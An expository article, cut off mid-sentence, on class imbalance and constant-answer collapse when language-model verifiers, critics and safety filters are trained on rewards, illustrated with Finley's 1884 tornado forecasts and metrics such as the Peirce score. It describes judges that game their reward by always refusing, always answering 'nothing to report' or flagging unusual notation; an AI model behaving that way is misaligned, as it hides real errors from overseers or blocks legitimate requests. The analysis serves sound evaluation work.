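# Class imbalance and constant-answer policies in rewards for judging rare events

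## Rare events and answers that never vary

Class imbalance means that one label far outnumbers the other among the cases a judge has to decide. Most requests to a chatbot are harmless and most card payments are honest, so a filter for harmful requests or a fraud detector works almost entirely on cases with nothing to find. Such a judge can score well by giving the common answer every time. This is now a practical problem for language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, because developers train them to check solutions, refuse dangerous requests and report anomalies, often by rewarding correct verdicts. A model trained this way can collapse, meaning that it drifts towards a constant policy, which gives the same verdict whatever the input.

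The difficulty is much older than computers. In the spring of 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, mostly twice a day, working from surface weather maps. Each forecast declared conditions in a district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode, pools the results for March, April and May:

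| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured success by accuracy, the share of all forecasts that came true. His pooled accuracy was 2,708 out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley's paper appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who announced "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have scored 98.2%. Changing Finley's 100 tornado forecasts to "no tornado" would have lost him 28 correct answers but gained him 72. Forecasting a tornado improves expected accuracy only if the tornado is more likely than not to occur.

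But Finley's forecasts did have skill. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculated that 100 tornado forecasts scattered at random over the same occasions would have caught about two tornadoes. Finley caught 28. Accuracy therefore ranked a skilled forecaster below a rule that had no skill, which is why Gilbert and others soon proposed scores that correct for this.

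### The basic rates

A flag is a verdict that the event is present. The base rate, π, is the share of cases in which the event really is present, here 51 out of 2,803, or 1.8%. Four other rates describe a judge's verdicts on those cases, and it is useful to compare Finley's rates with those of the two constant policies.

| Rate | Definition | Finley | Never flag | Always flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
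| Accuracy | Right verdicts ÷ all cases | 96.6% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Recall | Hits ÷ real events | 54.9% | 0% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | False alarms ÷ event-free cases | 2.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Precision | Hits ÷ flags | 28% | undefined | 1.8% |

Under either constant policy, recall equals the false alarm rate. The policy is no more likely to flag an event than a non-event, so its verdict carries no information about the case.

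The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the false alarm *ratio*, which is one minus precision. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page on forecast verification, gives Finley's ratio as 72%. His rate was 2.6%. The ratio divides his 72 false alarms by the 100 flags, while the rate divides them by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado. When events are rare, a judge can have a very low false alarm rate even if most of its flags are wrong.

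Accuracy combines recall and the false alarm rate in proportions that the base rate fixes:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false alarm rate)

With π at 1.8%, perfect recall adds only 1.8 percentage points to accuracy. False alarms on 2% of the occasions without a tornado subtract slightly more than that, so a forecaster who caught every tornado but raised that many false alarms would still have scored lower than one who never predicted a tornado.

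*Performance of Major Flare Watches from the Max Millennium Program (2001-2010)* (2015) assessed nine years of warnings about another rare event, the most powerful class of solar flares. The warnings had an accuracy of 0.938, lower than the programme would have scored by never issuing one. In trying to catch the flares, its forecasters predicted almost three times as many flare days as occurred, and the false alarms lowered their accuracy.

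### Training on a reward

Finley's pay did not depend on his score, but developers do train language models on scores much like his, through a procedure called reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the following loop.

1. The model receives a prompt and samples an answer. It picks each next piece of text at random according to its own probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers.
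2. A scoring rule gives the answer a number, the reward.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that answers with better scores become likelier and answers with worse scores less likely.
4. The loop starts again with other prompts, many thousands of times.

Researchers call the model in this loop a policy, meaning a rule that turns each input into probabilities over outputs. In the simplest version, the model receives only a single number from the scorer, with no explanation of why an answer was good.

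The number can come from several places. For matters of taste, developers usually collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model, a second model whose score stands in for the human preference. In mathematics or programming an answer key or a test suite can often settle the matter, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the usual arrangement there: a check of each response returns 1 or 0. Where no key exists, a learned verifier can judge whether a solution, or a single step in it, is correct. A critic goes further and says what is wrong with the output. (Reinforcement-learning texts also use "critic" for a network that predicts future reward, which is a different thing.)

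Developers increasingly train verifiers and critics through the same loop. The judge reads a solution, writes out some reasoning and ends with a verdict. It earns 1 if the verdict matches a known label and 0 if it does not. Averaged over the training cases, that reward is accuracy. The algorithm is therefore trying to raise Finley's percentage, and training rewards a judge that always gives the same verdict under the same conditions that give a constant forecaster a high score.

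A reward of 1 means little on a case where the model nearly always earns 1, so most algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward. The baseline is an estimate of what the model would ordinarily earn on that case, and the difference is called the advantage. The advantage multiplies the update, so a positive advantage makes the sampled answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger one in either direction changes the model more.

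An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that work) and lets them serve as one another's baseline. For each answer,

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

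Suppose a judge gives eight verdicts on one solution and six are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right verdict gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The update pushes the judge towards the correct verdict.

If all eight verdicts are the same, all eight rewards are too, so every advantage is zero and the case contributes nothing to the update, whether the verdicts are all right or all wrong. *Checking the Checkers* notes that groups with a single shared reward are common even when the scoring is faultless. The problem is worse for a judge with two possible verdicts than for a model solving problems, because unanimity alone is enough to remove the training signal. If a collapsed verifier is the only source of reward for another model, it gives every answer in a group the same score, and that model stops learning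 too.

### The verdict follows the majority

The constant policy compared with Finley's forecasts never flagged an event, but a constant policy can also flag every case. If the reward counts misses and false alarms equally, it favours the constant answer that matches the more common label in the training data. Which label is more common depends on where the data come from.

*RL Tango* (2025) describes the opposite case. The project trained a solver of mathematics problems alongside a verifier that judged its attempts. Most early attempts were wrong, and under ordinary GRPO the verifier soon answered "incorrect" to everything. In Finley's terms, the verifier flagged every case, so its recall was perfect and its false alarm rate was 100%. The rare class, which it never predicted, was the correct solution. If the solver had been strong from the start, the same pressure would have favoured "correct".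 The pressure can also reverse within one training run, once the solver gets more than half its problems right.

The same reasoning applies outside mathematics. A model trained mostly on harmful requests, and rewarded for handling both harmful and harmless ones properly, can collect most of the reward by refusing everything. A monitor that reads logs in which almost nothing goes wrong will almost always be right if it answers "nothing to report". The labelling process can also cause imbalance. *StepWiser* (2025), which trains a judge of individual reasoning steps, found that its labelling method could leave the labels highly imbalanced, and discarded examples of the more common label until the two were equal in number.

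The common label differs from one study to the next, so naming the verdict avoids the confusion that "positive" and "negative" can cause. A tornado is the positive case in a forecaster's table, while *RL Tango* counts incorrect solutions as negatives, even though they are what an error-finder looks for.

### Three situations behind one symptom

When a judge gives the same answer every time, or a constant policy tops a table of results, the cause may lie in the reward, the learning process or the metric, and each calls for a different remedy.

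Sometimes the constant policy is the best one available. With the maps he had, Finley's tornado forecasts came true 28% of the time. If he had been paid for accuracy, he would have earned most by never forecasting a tornado, unless he could pick out a smaller set of occasions on which one was likelier than not. A learning algorithm that settles on the same policy under those terms has learned correctly. More training of the same kind will not help; the judge needs better evidence or greater ability, or else its designers must change how the reward scores each kind of mistake. According to the US National Weather Service, in *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William B. Hazen ordered an end to tornado forecasting in 1887 because he believed that predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes themselves. For anyone who accepts that valuation, it is reason enough never to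 forecast a tornado, however good the forecaster.

A judge can also get stuck on a constant policy because training cannot reach a better one from there, even if the judge could represent the better policy and would earn more reward with it. This can happen in GRPO through silent groups, whose answers all receive the same reward and so provide no learning signal. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that any one answer is right. If a judge has drifted so far towards "nothing wrong" that it flags a real event only one time in a hundred, a real event produces a mixed group about 8% of the time with groups of eight. If real events are also as rare as Finley's tornadoes, roughly one group in 700 contains a correct flag. Once the judge stops sampling flags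 altogether, no group does, and the algorithm has no evidence that flagging can earn more reward.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes the same problem in a model that answers questions. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer is on a broad plateau where the reward is zero in nearly every direction. A slightly higher chance of the right answer would raise the expected reward, but training gets no signal of this if the model never samples that answer. The paper calls such states "spurious local optima". A judge stuck on a constant verdict, by contrast, still earns reward on every common case, so the problem is harder to notice from the reward curve.

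In the remaining situation, the constant policy only looks good because the metric is poor. This happened to Finley, who was not optimizing for a reward and did not settle on a constant answer. His forecasts were useful, but a badly chosen percentage made them look worse than always forecasting no tornado. No retraining is needed in such a case, but a developer who uses accuracy to choose between two versions of a judge may discard the one that works, even when training has gone well.

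A metric problem is the easiest of these to diagnose, because recall and the false alarm rate reveal it immediately. Telling a trap from a best available policy takes an experiment, such as continuing to train a judge that already discriminates between cases on the same reward. If it keeps discriminating, the earlier collapse was probably a trap. If it returns to a single verdict, the reward itself is the more likely cause. *RL Tango* calls its verifier's collapse "a trivial but locally stable solution", which suggests a trap, and a perfect verifier would certainly have earned more reward than one that always answered "incorrect". But if the verifier could not yet tell right solutions from wrong ones early in training, "incorrect" was also the best answer it had, and the collapse may have become a trap only later, when the verifier might have learned to do better.

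## How the reward sets the best constant answer

A verdict and the truth can combine in four ways, so a reward for verdicts comes down to four payoffs.

| | Event present | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | r_TP (hit) | r_FP (false alarm) |
| Judge stays silent | r_FN (miss) | r_TN (correct silence) |

The subscripts abbreviate true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative, where "positive" means a flag. An accuracy reward sets r_TP and r_TN to 1 and the other two to 0. Anyone who knows the payoffs and the base rate π can work out what each constant policy will earn per case, before any training takes place:

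always flag = π × r_TP + (1 − π) × r_FP

never flag = π × r_FN + (1 − π) × r_TN

Under an accuracy reward these come to π and 1 − π, so silence is the better constant answer whenever events make up less than half the cases. Other payoffs can reverse that. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (Shifman Abukasis, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which 1,000 people arrive at a hospital, 100 of them infected with COVID-19. Missing an infected person costs $19 and a false alarm costs $1. Calling everyone healthy costs $1,900 and calling everyone infected costs $900, although nine people in ten are healthy. A rule that flags the 200 people with a high fever, 80 of whom are infected, costs $500 and beats both.

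### When a flag pays

A judge that has read the case usually knows more than the base rate. Let p be the probability that the event is present, given everything the judge has seen. The same sums apply with p in place of π, and flagging earns more than silence when

p × (r_TP − r_FN) > (1 − p) × (r_TN − r_FP)

The bracket on the left is what a correct verdict gains over a wrong one when there is an event, and the bracket on the right is what it gains when there is none. Solving for p gives a threshold, t, above which a flag pays:

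t = (r_TN − r_FP) / [(r_TN − r_FP) + (r_TP − r_FN)]

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule in terms of costs. Olaya, Verbeke and colleagues (2021), in *To do or not to do*, wrote it in terms of benefits, as here. With an accuracy reward, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. Comparing π with t shows which of the two constant policies is better. But a constant policy is the best possible policy only if p is on the same side of t in every case the judge sees.

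The threshold can be far from 50%. In an example from Elkan, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves the payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is honest. For a $10 payment, the bank should refuse if the chance of fraud exceeds about 40%. For a $1,000 payment, the threshold is below 4%, so the bank should refuse many large payments that are probably honest.

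The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two brackets, so multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all four, does not change it. For example, the threshold stays at 50% if a developer replaces rewards of 1 and 0 with +1 and −1, hoping the penalty will discourage the model from never flagging the event.

Some rewards make a constant policy optimal however good the evidence is. Elkan calls a set of costs "reasonable" only if each wrong verdict costs more than the right one. Suppose a developer gives a critic a reward of 1 for every real error it finds and 0 for anything else. A false alarm then earns the same reward as a correct silence, so the threshold for flagging is zero and flagging never lowers the critic's reward. If a hit instead earns no more than a miss, and false alarms are penalized, permanent silence is optimal.

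The imbalance can also be less obvious, as in *SEVA* (2026), which trained a language model to judge whether a source supports a claim. For a "Not Attributable" verdict, the reward also scored the type of error and the proposed correction, while for a claim that the source supported, it gave only a single number. The trained model gave the "Not Attributable" verdict too often, with 35.9% false alarms on one benchmark. *SEVA* attributes this to the uneven reward, which is plausible, but it left the obvious test, normalizing the reward separately for each label, to future work.

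### One detector under two rewards

Suppose that events occur in 1% of cases, and that a detector has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Over 10,000 cases it produces the following verdicts:

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Detector stays silent | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Following the detector gives the right answer in 9,485 of 10,000 cases, an accuracy of 94.85%. Never flagging would be right in 9,900 cases, or 99%. An alarm raises the probability of an event from 1% to 80 ÷ 575, or 13.9%, a large increase but still far below 50%. A judge that has only this detector and is rewarded for accuracy therefore does best by ignoring every alarm.

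Older learning methods also end up giving a constant answer. Elkan notes that when all classes but one are rare, the decision-tree program C4.5 often prunes its tree to a single node that gives every case the common label.

If the reward is instead 99 for a hit and 1 for a correct silence, and still 0 for a miss or a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. The probability of an event is 13.9% when there is an alarm and 20 ÷ 9,425, or about 0.2%, when there isn't. The first is well above the threshold and the second is well below it, so the judge should now follow the detector in every case.

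| Policy | Average reward, accuracy | Average reward, hits pay 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Always flag | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Follow the detector | 0.9485 | 1.73 |
| Perfect judge | 1.00 | 1.98 |

The two constant policies tie because the payoffs are in inverse proportion to how often each kind of case occurs.

Following the detector beats both constant answers as long as a hit is worth between about 6.2 and 470 correct silences, so the value need not be exactly 99. The detector gives 495 false alarms for 80 hits, or about 6.2 per hit, so following it beats always staying silent once a hit is worth more than that. It also stays silent correctly in 9,405 cases and wrongly in 20, a ratio of about 470 to 1. If a hit is worth more than 470 correct silences, even a case without an alarm is worth flagging, and the best policy is to flag everything.

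Language-model verifiers can get close to that upper limit. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) compared models that check an agent's actions before they run with a policy that rejects everything and costs nothing to operate. The comparison depends on a weight w = (1 − π) × cost of a false rejection ÷ (π × cost of a miss), which falls as misses become relatively more costly. At low weights, having the verifier judge longer stretches of actions appeared best. But the best of these longer checks beat blanket rejection by at most 0.03 in five of the settings and 0.08 in another, on a scale where a perfect verifier would score 1. The paper concludes that a developer who weighs misses that heavily needs a stronger verifier.

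### How strong the evidence has to be

The detector flags 80% of events and 5% of non-events. The ratio of these rates, 16, is called the likelihood ratio. An alarm multiplies the odds of an event by this ratio, so at a base rate of 1%, it raises the odds from 1:99 to 16:99.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turns this into a minimum. For a flag to be right with probability of at least α, the likelihood ratio must be at least

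[α ÷ (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) ÷ π]

For a flag to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio must be at least 9 at a base rate of 10%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. This minimum applies to any method, including human judgement. Our detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8%, with no loss of recall, before its alarms increased an accuracy reward. Pollanen studies the prediction of violent re-arrest among defendants awaiting trial, where base rates are mostly 2–5% and existing tools reach likelihood ratios of only about 2 to 6.

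Rescaling a judge's confidence does not solve this problem, because a rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at every cut-off unchanged. Recalibration does make stated probabilities match observed frequencies, which the threshold rule requires. A judge with finer gradations than alarm and no alarm can help, since it could flag only its most suspicious cases, for which the likelihood ratio may be much higher.

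How much this helps depends on whether the evidence is nearly conclusive in some cases. Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance*, calculated how far the best possible classifier could reduce the expected loss of the better constant answer as one class became rarer. When each class's scores followed a bell curve, a classifier that removed 80% of the loss with balanced classes removed only half of it at an imbalance of about 10 to 1, and a quarter at about 50 to 1. Weaker classifiers did almost no better than the constant answer by 20 to 1. The exception was a pair of flat, partly overlapping distributions, in which many cases of each class had scores that never occurred in the other. With these distributions, the relative gain persisted at any degree of imbalance.

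In these calculations a difference in costs has exactly the same effect as a difference in frequency, so an imbalance of 100 to 1 needs a cost ratio of similar size to cancel it. In a companion paper, *Learning to Live with False Alarms*, Drummond and Holte argue that the costs "must exist in the application", which rules out choosing payoffs just to make the judge raise alarms. A larger payoff for hits does not make an alarm more reliable. Whatever the reward, 495 of the detector's 575 alarms are false, and someone has to deal with them.

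### Mistakes in the labels

So far the reward has depended on the truth, but in practice it depends on recorded labels. Suppose that labellers wrongly record an event in 1% of the event-free cases and make no other mistakes. Among 10,000 cases they record the 100 real events and 99 false ones, so about half of the recorded events never happened. In general, if labellers miss no events and wrongly record one in a share e of event-free cases,

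share of recorded events that are false = (1 − π) × e ÷ [π + (1 − π) × e]

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives the general version, which also allows for missed events. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of content every day. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the recorded violations false. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, subject to a minimum recall.

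Such mistakes limit any judge's score. If they are random, nobody can predict which event-free cases will be falsely labeled. In the example, a judge that always knew the truth would match 99.01% of the labels and have a measured recall of 50%, while a judge that never reported an event would match 98.01%. Foody (2023) likewise shows in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that a highly accurate classifier can score badly against imperfect labels.

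The effect is worse with the steeper payoffs. When a judge knows that a case is event-free, there is still a 1% chance that the label records an event, so a flag earns 99 × 1%, or 0.99 on average. Silence earns 1 × 99%, which is also 0.99, so the judge loses nothing by raising an alarm it knows to be false. Averaged over all cases, always flagging now earns 1.97, the same as perfect judgement and more than the detector's 1.77. If the labellers' error rate rises above 1%, flagging everything earns more than judging every case correctly. The payoffs that favoured the detector when the labels were clean would now train it to flag everything.

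A smaller payoff for hits avoids this. With these labels, following the detector is the better choice if a hit is worth between about 6 and 82 correct silences; with clean labels the upper limit was 470. Menon and colleagues show how to find a suitable value without knowing the error rate. They prove that the rule with the lowest average of miss rate and false alarm rate on the noisy labels also has the lowest average on the true ones, provided the labeling errors are random within each class. In the example, this means setting the payoffs from the recorded frequencies, 9,801 to 199, so that a hit is worth about 49 correct silences. The figure of 99 came from the true base rate, which can no longer be read from the labels.

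Real labelling mistakes are often systematic and more common than this. The survey *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 answers that automatic checkers had rejected as wrong. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and had most often been rejected because their language, format or notation differed from the expected form. A judge trained on such labels can learn to flag unusual notation, which earns reward without finding any errors. The survey also reports that about 20% of labels are wrong in PRM800K, a widely used collection of judgements on steps in mathematical solutions.

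Labels can also omit real events, which pushes a judge towards reporting nothing. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested language-model judges on answers that were supposed to follow a source. Its labels recorded an error only if the answer had adopted a particular false claim, but the judges also flagged answers that had avoided it. Reviewers examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that 22 of the answers contained some other error. Two more were labelling mistakes, one was unclear, and none was a real false alarm. The sample was small and deliberately selected, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But an accuracy reward based on those labels would have penalized the judges for at least 22 correct flags.

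### Bad payoffs or weak evidence

Whether a judge is wrong to never flag an event depends on the relative harm of misses and false alarms. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the judge ignores the 80%/5% detector only because an accuracy reward weights the two mistakes equally, and correcting the weights will fix this. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the judge is right not to flag on evidence this weak, and a reward that makes it flag leads to worse decisions. Finley's forecasts had 72 false alarms for 28 hits, so they were worth issuing if catching a tornado was worth more than about 2.6 times as much as avoiding a false alarm.

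If the rewards reflect the real stakes but the evidence is still too weak, designers can look for better evidence or ask an easier question. Drummond and Holte recommend trying an easier question before any new algorithm. One of them had worked on predicting wheel failures on trains, and they suggest predicting whether any wheel on an axle, or on a whole car, will fail. A car has eight wheels, so this event is less rare than the failure of a particular wheel, and a warning about the car may be nearly as useful to inspectors.

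## Metrics that give a constant answer no credit

When events make up 1% of cases, a judge that never flags is 99% accurate, so a developer who watches only accuracy during training can miss a collapse to that constant answer. Other metrics score both constant policies, always flagging and never flagging, at or near the bottom of the scale or at another easily recognized fixed value. These metrics differ in nearly every other respect, including how highly they score a useful judge.

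Most of these metrics combine recall with specificity, which is the share of event-free cases that the judge leaves unflagged, or one minus the false alarm rate. Some use the harmonic mean, 2xy ÷ (x + y), which is closer to the smaller of the two numbers and is zero if either is zero. The table shows seven metrics for the earlier detector, which has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, at a base rate of 1%. The coin toss is a judge that flags half the cases at random.

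| Metric | Definition | Never flag | Always flag | Coin toss | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right verdicts ÷ all cases | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.949 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Matthews correlation | Correlation between verdict and truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
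| Peirce score (Youden's index) | Recall − false alarm rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Squared geometric mean | Recall × specificity | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Harmonic mean of the class accuracies | Harmonic mean of recall and specificity | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with verdict and truth each coded as 0 or 1:

(hits × correct silences − misses × false alarms) ÷ √(flags × silences × events × non-events)

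For a constant policy this comes to zero divided by zero, which convention sets to 0.

All the detector's scores come from the same 10,000 verdicts. F1 and the Matthews correlation are low because they are sensitive to precision, and only 13.9% of the detector's flags are right. If half the cases contained an event, with recall and the false alarm rate unchanged, F1 would be 0.86 and the Matthews correlation 0.76. The last four metrics in the table would not change. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, call a measure base-rate independent if recall and the false alarm rate alone determine it. They point out that with any other measure, a change in the score may come from the data rather than the forecaster. This can easily happen to a verifier trained alongside a solver, as in *RL Tango*. As the solver improves, errors become rarer, and the verifier's F1 for finding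 them can fall even if the verifier is as good as before.

Balanced accuracy and the Peirce score don't depend on the base rate, so they don't show precision. The detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.875 even though it raises 495 false alarms for 80 hits. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that even balanced accuracy may overestimate clinical usefulness for this reason. Reports that use either metric should therefore also give precision at the base rate expected in use.

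### F1 and the choice of positive class

F1 can also be written as 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). The formula leaves out correct decisions not to flag, so a judge gains nothing from the easy cases and a policy of never flagging scores zero. This works only if the rare verdict is treated as the "positive" one, whose precision and recall go into F1.

In one of the data sets behind *StepWiser*, 70.2% of reasoning steps carried the label "correct". If "correct" is the positive class, a judge that always answers "correct" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 70.2%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.702 ÷ 1.702, or 0.825. The same judge scores 0 if flawed steps are the positive class. Reversing the classes in the 1% example gives the silent judge a higher F1 than the detector, at 0.995 against 0.973.

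Treating errors as the positive class does not stop a constant policy from scoring well when errors are common. A policy that always flags an error earns an F1 of 2π ÷ (1 + π), where π is the error rate. That is about 0.02 when 1% of answers are wrong, but 0.89 when a weak solver gets 80% of its problems wrong. An F1 score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of the better constant policy.

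### Equitability and Peirce's score

Gandin and Murphy proposed a general test for such metrics in 1992 and called it equitability. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) restates its two requirements. All random forecasts, including constant ones, must have the same expected score, usually zero. The score must also be a weighted sum of the four cells of the table of verdicts, with weights that may depend on the base rate but not on the forecasts.

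The first requirement is needed because, if two forecasters without skill can expect different scores, a forecaster with some skill can rank below the higher-scoring one. That forecaster would expect a better score from ignoring the weather data and guessing at whatever rate the metric favours.

Together, the requirements leave essentially one score. The weights are payoffs, so the earlier symbols will do. Setting both constant policies to zero and a perfect judge to 1 gives three equations:

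always flag: π × r_TP + (1 − π) × r_FP = 0

never flag: π × r_FN + (1 − π) × r_TN = 0

perfect: π × r_TP + (1 − π) × r_TN = 1

There are four unknowns, but one of them is redundant. The data fix the number of events and non-events, so a bonus on every event-free case, balanced by a deduction on every event, leaves each judge's average unchanged. That makes it possible to set r_TN to 0. The second equation then makes r_FN zero as well, the third gives r_TP = 1 ÷ π, and the first gives r_FP = −1 ÷ (1 − π). Averaged over all cases, the score is

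recall − false alarm rate

The philosopher Charles Peirce proposed this score in 1884, in response to Finley. Finley's forecasts have a Peirce score of 0.52, while always forecasting "no tornado" scores 0. Balanced accuracy is the same measure on another scale, since it equals the Peirce score plus one, divided by two.

At a base rate of 1%, these payoffs give 100 for a hit and subtract about 1.01 for a false alarm. This is the previous section's 99-to-1 reward with a different zero point and unit. The Peirce score therefore implies a specific trade-off between hits and false alarms, and a judge that maximizes it flags every case in which the probability of an event exceeds the base rate. A developer who would not accept 99 false alarms to gain one hit can use the score to detect a collapse but should not train on it.

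Hogan and colleagues think the second requirement can safely be dropped, and they have a good case for comparing weather forecasts. But the requirement is useful in training, because when the payoffs are known in advance, each verdict can be rewarded separately. Under F1 or the Matthews correlation, the value of one more hit depends on all the other verdicts in the batch.

Without the second requirement, more scores qualify. Hogan and colleagues show that the Peirce score stays equitable when multiplied by any positive factor that depends only on the base rate, π, and the share of cases flagged, q. The Matthews correlation is one example, since it equals the Peirce score × √[π(1 − π) ÷ q(1 − q)]. The "equitable threat score", popular in meteorology, is not quite equitable. It compares hits with the number expected by chance, but lucky runs raise it by more than unlucky runs lower it, so random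 forecasts average slightly above zero. The excess falls below 0.01 with more than about 30 forecasts, so it is harmless in most tests of language models.

The last two metrics in the table fail the first requirement by much more. A judge that flags at random with probability q has a recall of q and a specificity of 1 − q. Their product, q(1 − q), is zero for both constant policies but 0.25 for a coin toss. A cautious judge that finds a fifth of all events and never raises a false alarm has a product of 0.20 and a harmonic mean of 0.33, both below the coin toss's 0.25 and 0.50. The Peirce score is 0.20 for the cautious judge and 0 for the coin toss. A metric can therefore give constant answers no credit and still rank a useful judge below a random one.

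### Scores that fade as events get rarer

At a base rate of 0.1%, the same detector's F1 would be 0.03 and its Matthews correlation 0.11, because it would have only a tenth as many events to detect and would raise slightly more false alarms. The Peirce score would still be 0.75, provided that recall stayed the same.

In practice, the difference between recall and the false alarm rate often shrinks towards zero as events become rarer. Ferro and Stephenson examined 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland and gradually raised the amount of rain that counted as an event. Recall and the false alarm rate both fell towards zero, so the difference between them did too. This happened because raising the threshold makes the task harder, as a downpour is harder to forecast than rain, and not because the score depends on the base rate. We can therefore learn little from a score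 near zero about whether the forecasts are good for events that rare.

An earlier remedy, the extreme dependency score, used only recall and the base rate. Because it ignored false alarms, always predicting the event earned a perfect score. Ferro and Stephenson replaced it with the extremal dependence index (EDI), where F is the false alarm rate and H is recall:

EDI = (log F − log H) ÷ (log F + log H)

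The index compares how quickly recall and the false alarm rate shrink as events become more extreme. If a forecaster's recall falls from 10% to 1% while the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the Peirce score drops from 0.09 to about 0.01. The index stays at one third because recall is the square root of the false alarm rate in both cases. Random forecasts, for which the two rates are equal, score 0. At Eskdalemuir, the index settled near two thirds for the heaviest rain.

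The index is still a poor guard against collapse. It equals 1 whenever there are no misses, provided the other three cells are not empty, so a judge that flagged every case except one harmless one would score 1. A symmetric version (SEDI) adds terms in 1 − F and 1 − H, and is undefined if any cell is empty. Ferro and Stephenson prevent the problem by requiring that the cut-off first be adjusted until there are as many flags as events, but a judge that only answers yes or no has no cut-off to adjust. Meteorologists are still developing the index, and Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, ask whether it is useful beyond rare events. The language-model benchmarks described below use simpler scores.

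### The forecaster's dilemma

A good metric cannot make up for a badly chosen set of test cases. Suppose a safety team tests a filter only on 500 harmful requests. Recall is the only rate the team can measure, and a filter that blocks everything scores 100%.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) studies the same mistake in public judgements of forecasters, who attract attention mainly after a disaster. If people examine forecasts only after catastrophes, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. After an earthquake killed 309 people at L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a trial over the failure to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

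The paper demonstrates this with a simulation of 10,000 cases. The quantity to be forecast varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a third of its variance was predictable. One forecaster knew the predictable part, another always forecast the long-run average, and an "extremist" took the first forecaster's number and added 2.5. Their average errors were:

| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
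|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The absurd forecast scores best when only the extreme cases are counted. This happens when the events are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the signal strong enough, the best forecaster ranked first on the extreme cases too. But rare events are often hard to predict, so the signal will often be too weak for that.

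Scoring only cases with a particular outcome can reward a constant answer. Recall, for example, is computed only on real events, so it needs to be reported with the false alarm rate on event-free cases. Selecting cases by forecast doesn't create this problem, so a team can safely measure precision by collecting everything its filter flagged and calculating the share that was harmful.

### Why an honest probability is not enough

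If a judge stated a probability instead of a verdict, developers would normally use a proper score, which means that reporting its actual estimate gives the judge the best expected score by that estimate. The best known proper score for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A judge that says 30% receives a penalty of 0.49 if the event occurs and 0.09 if it does not.

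Properness does not rule out a constant answer. A judge that ignores the case and always states the base rate pays, on average,

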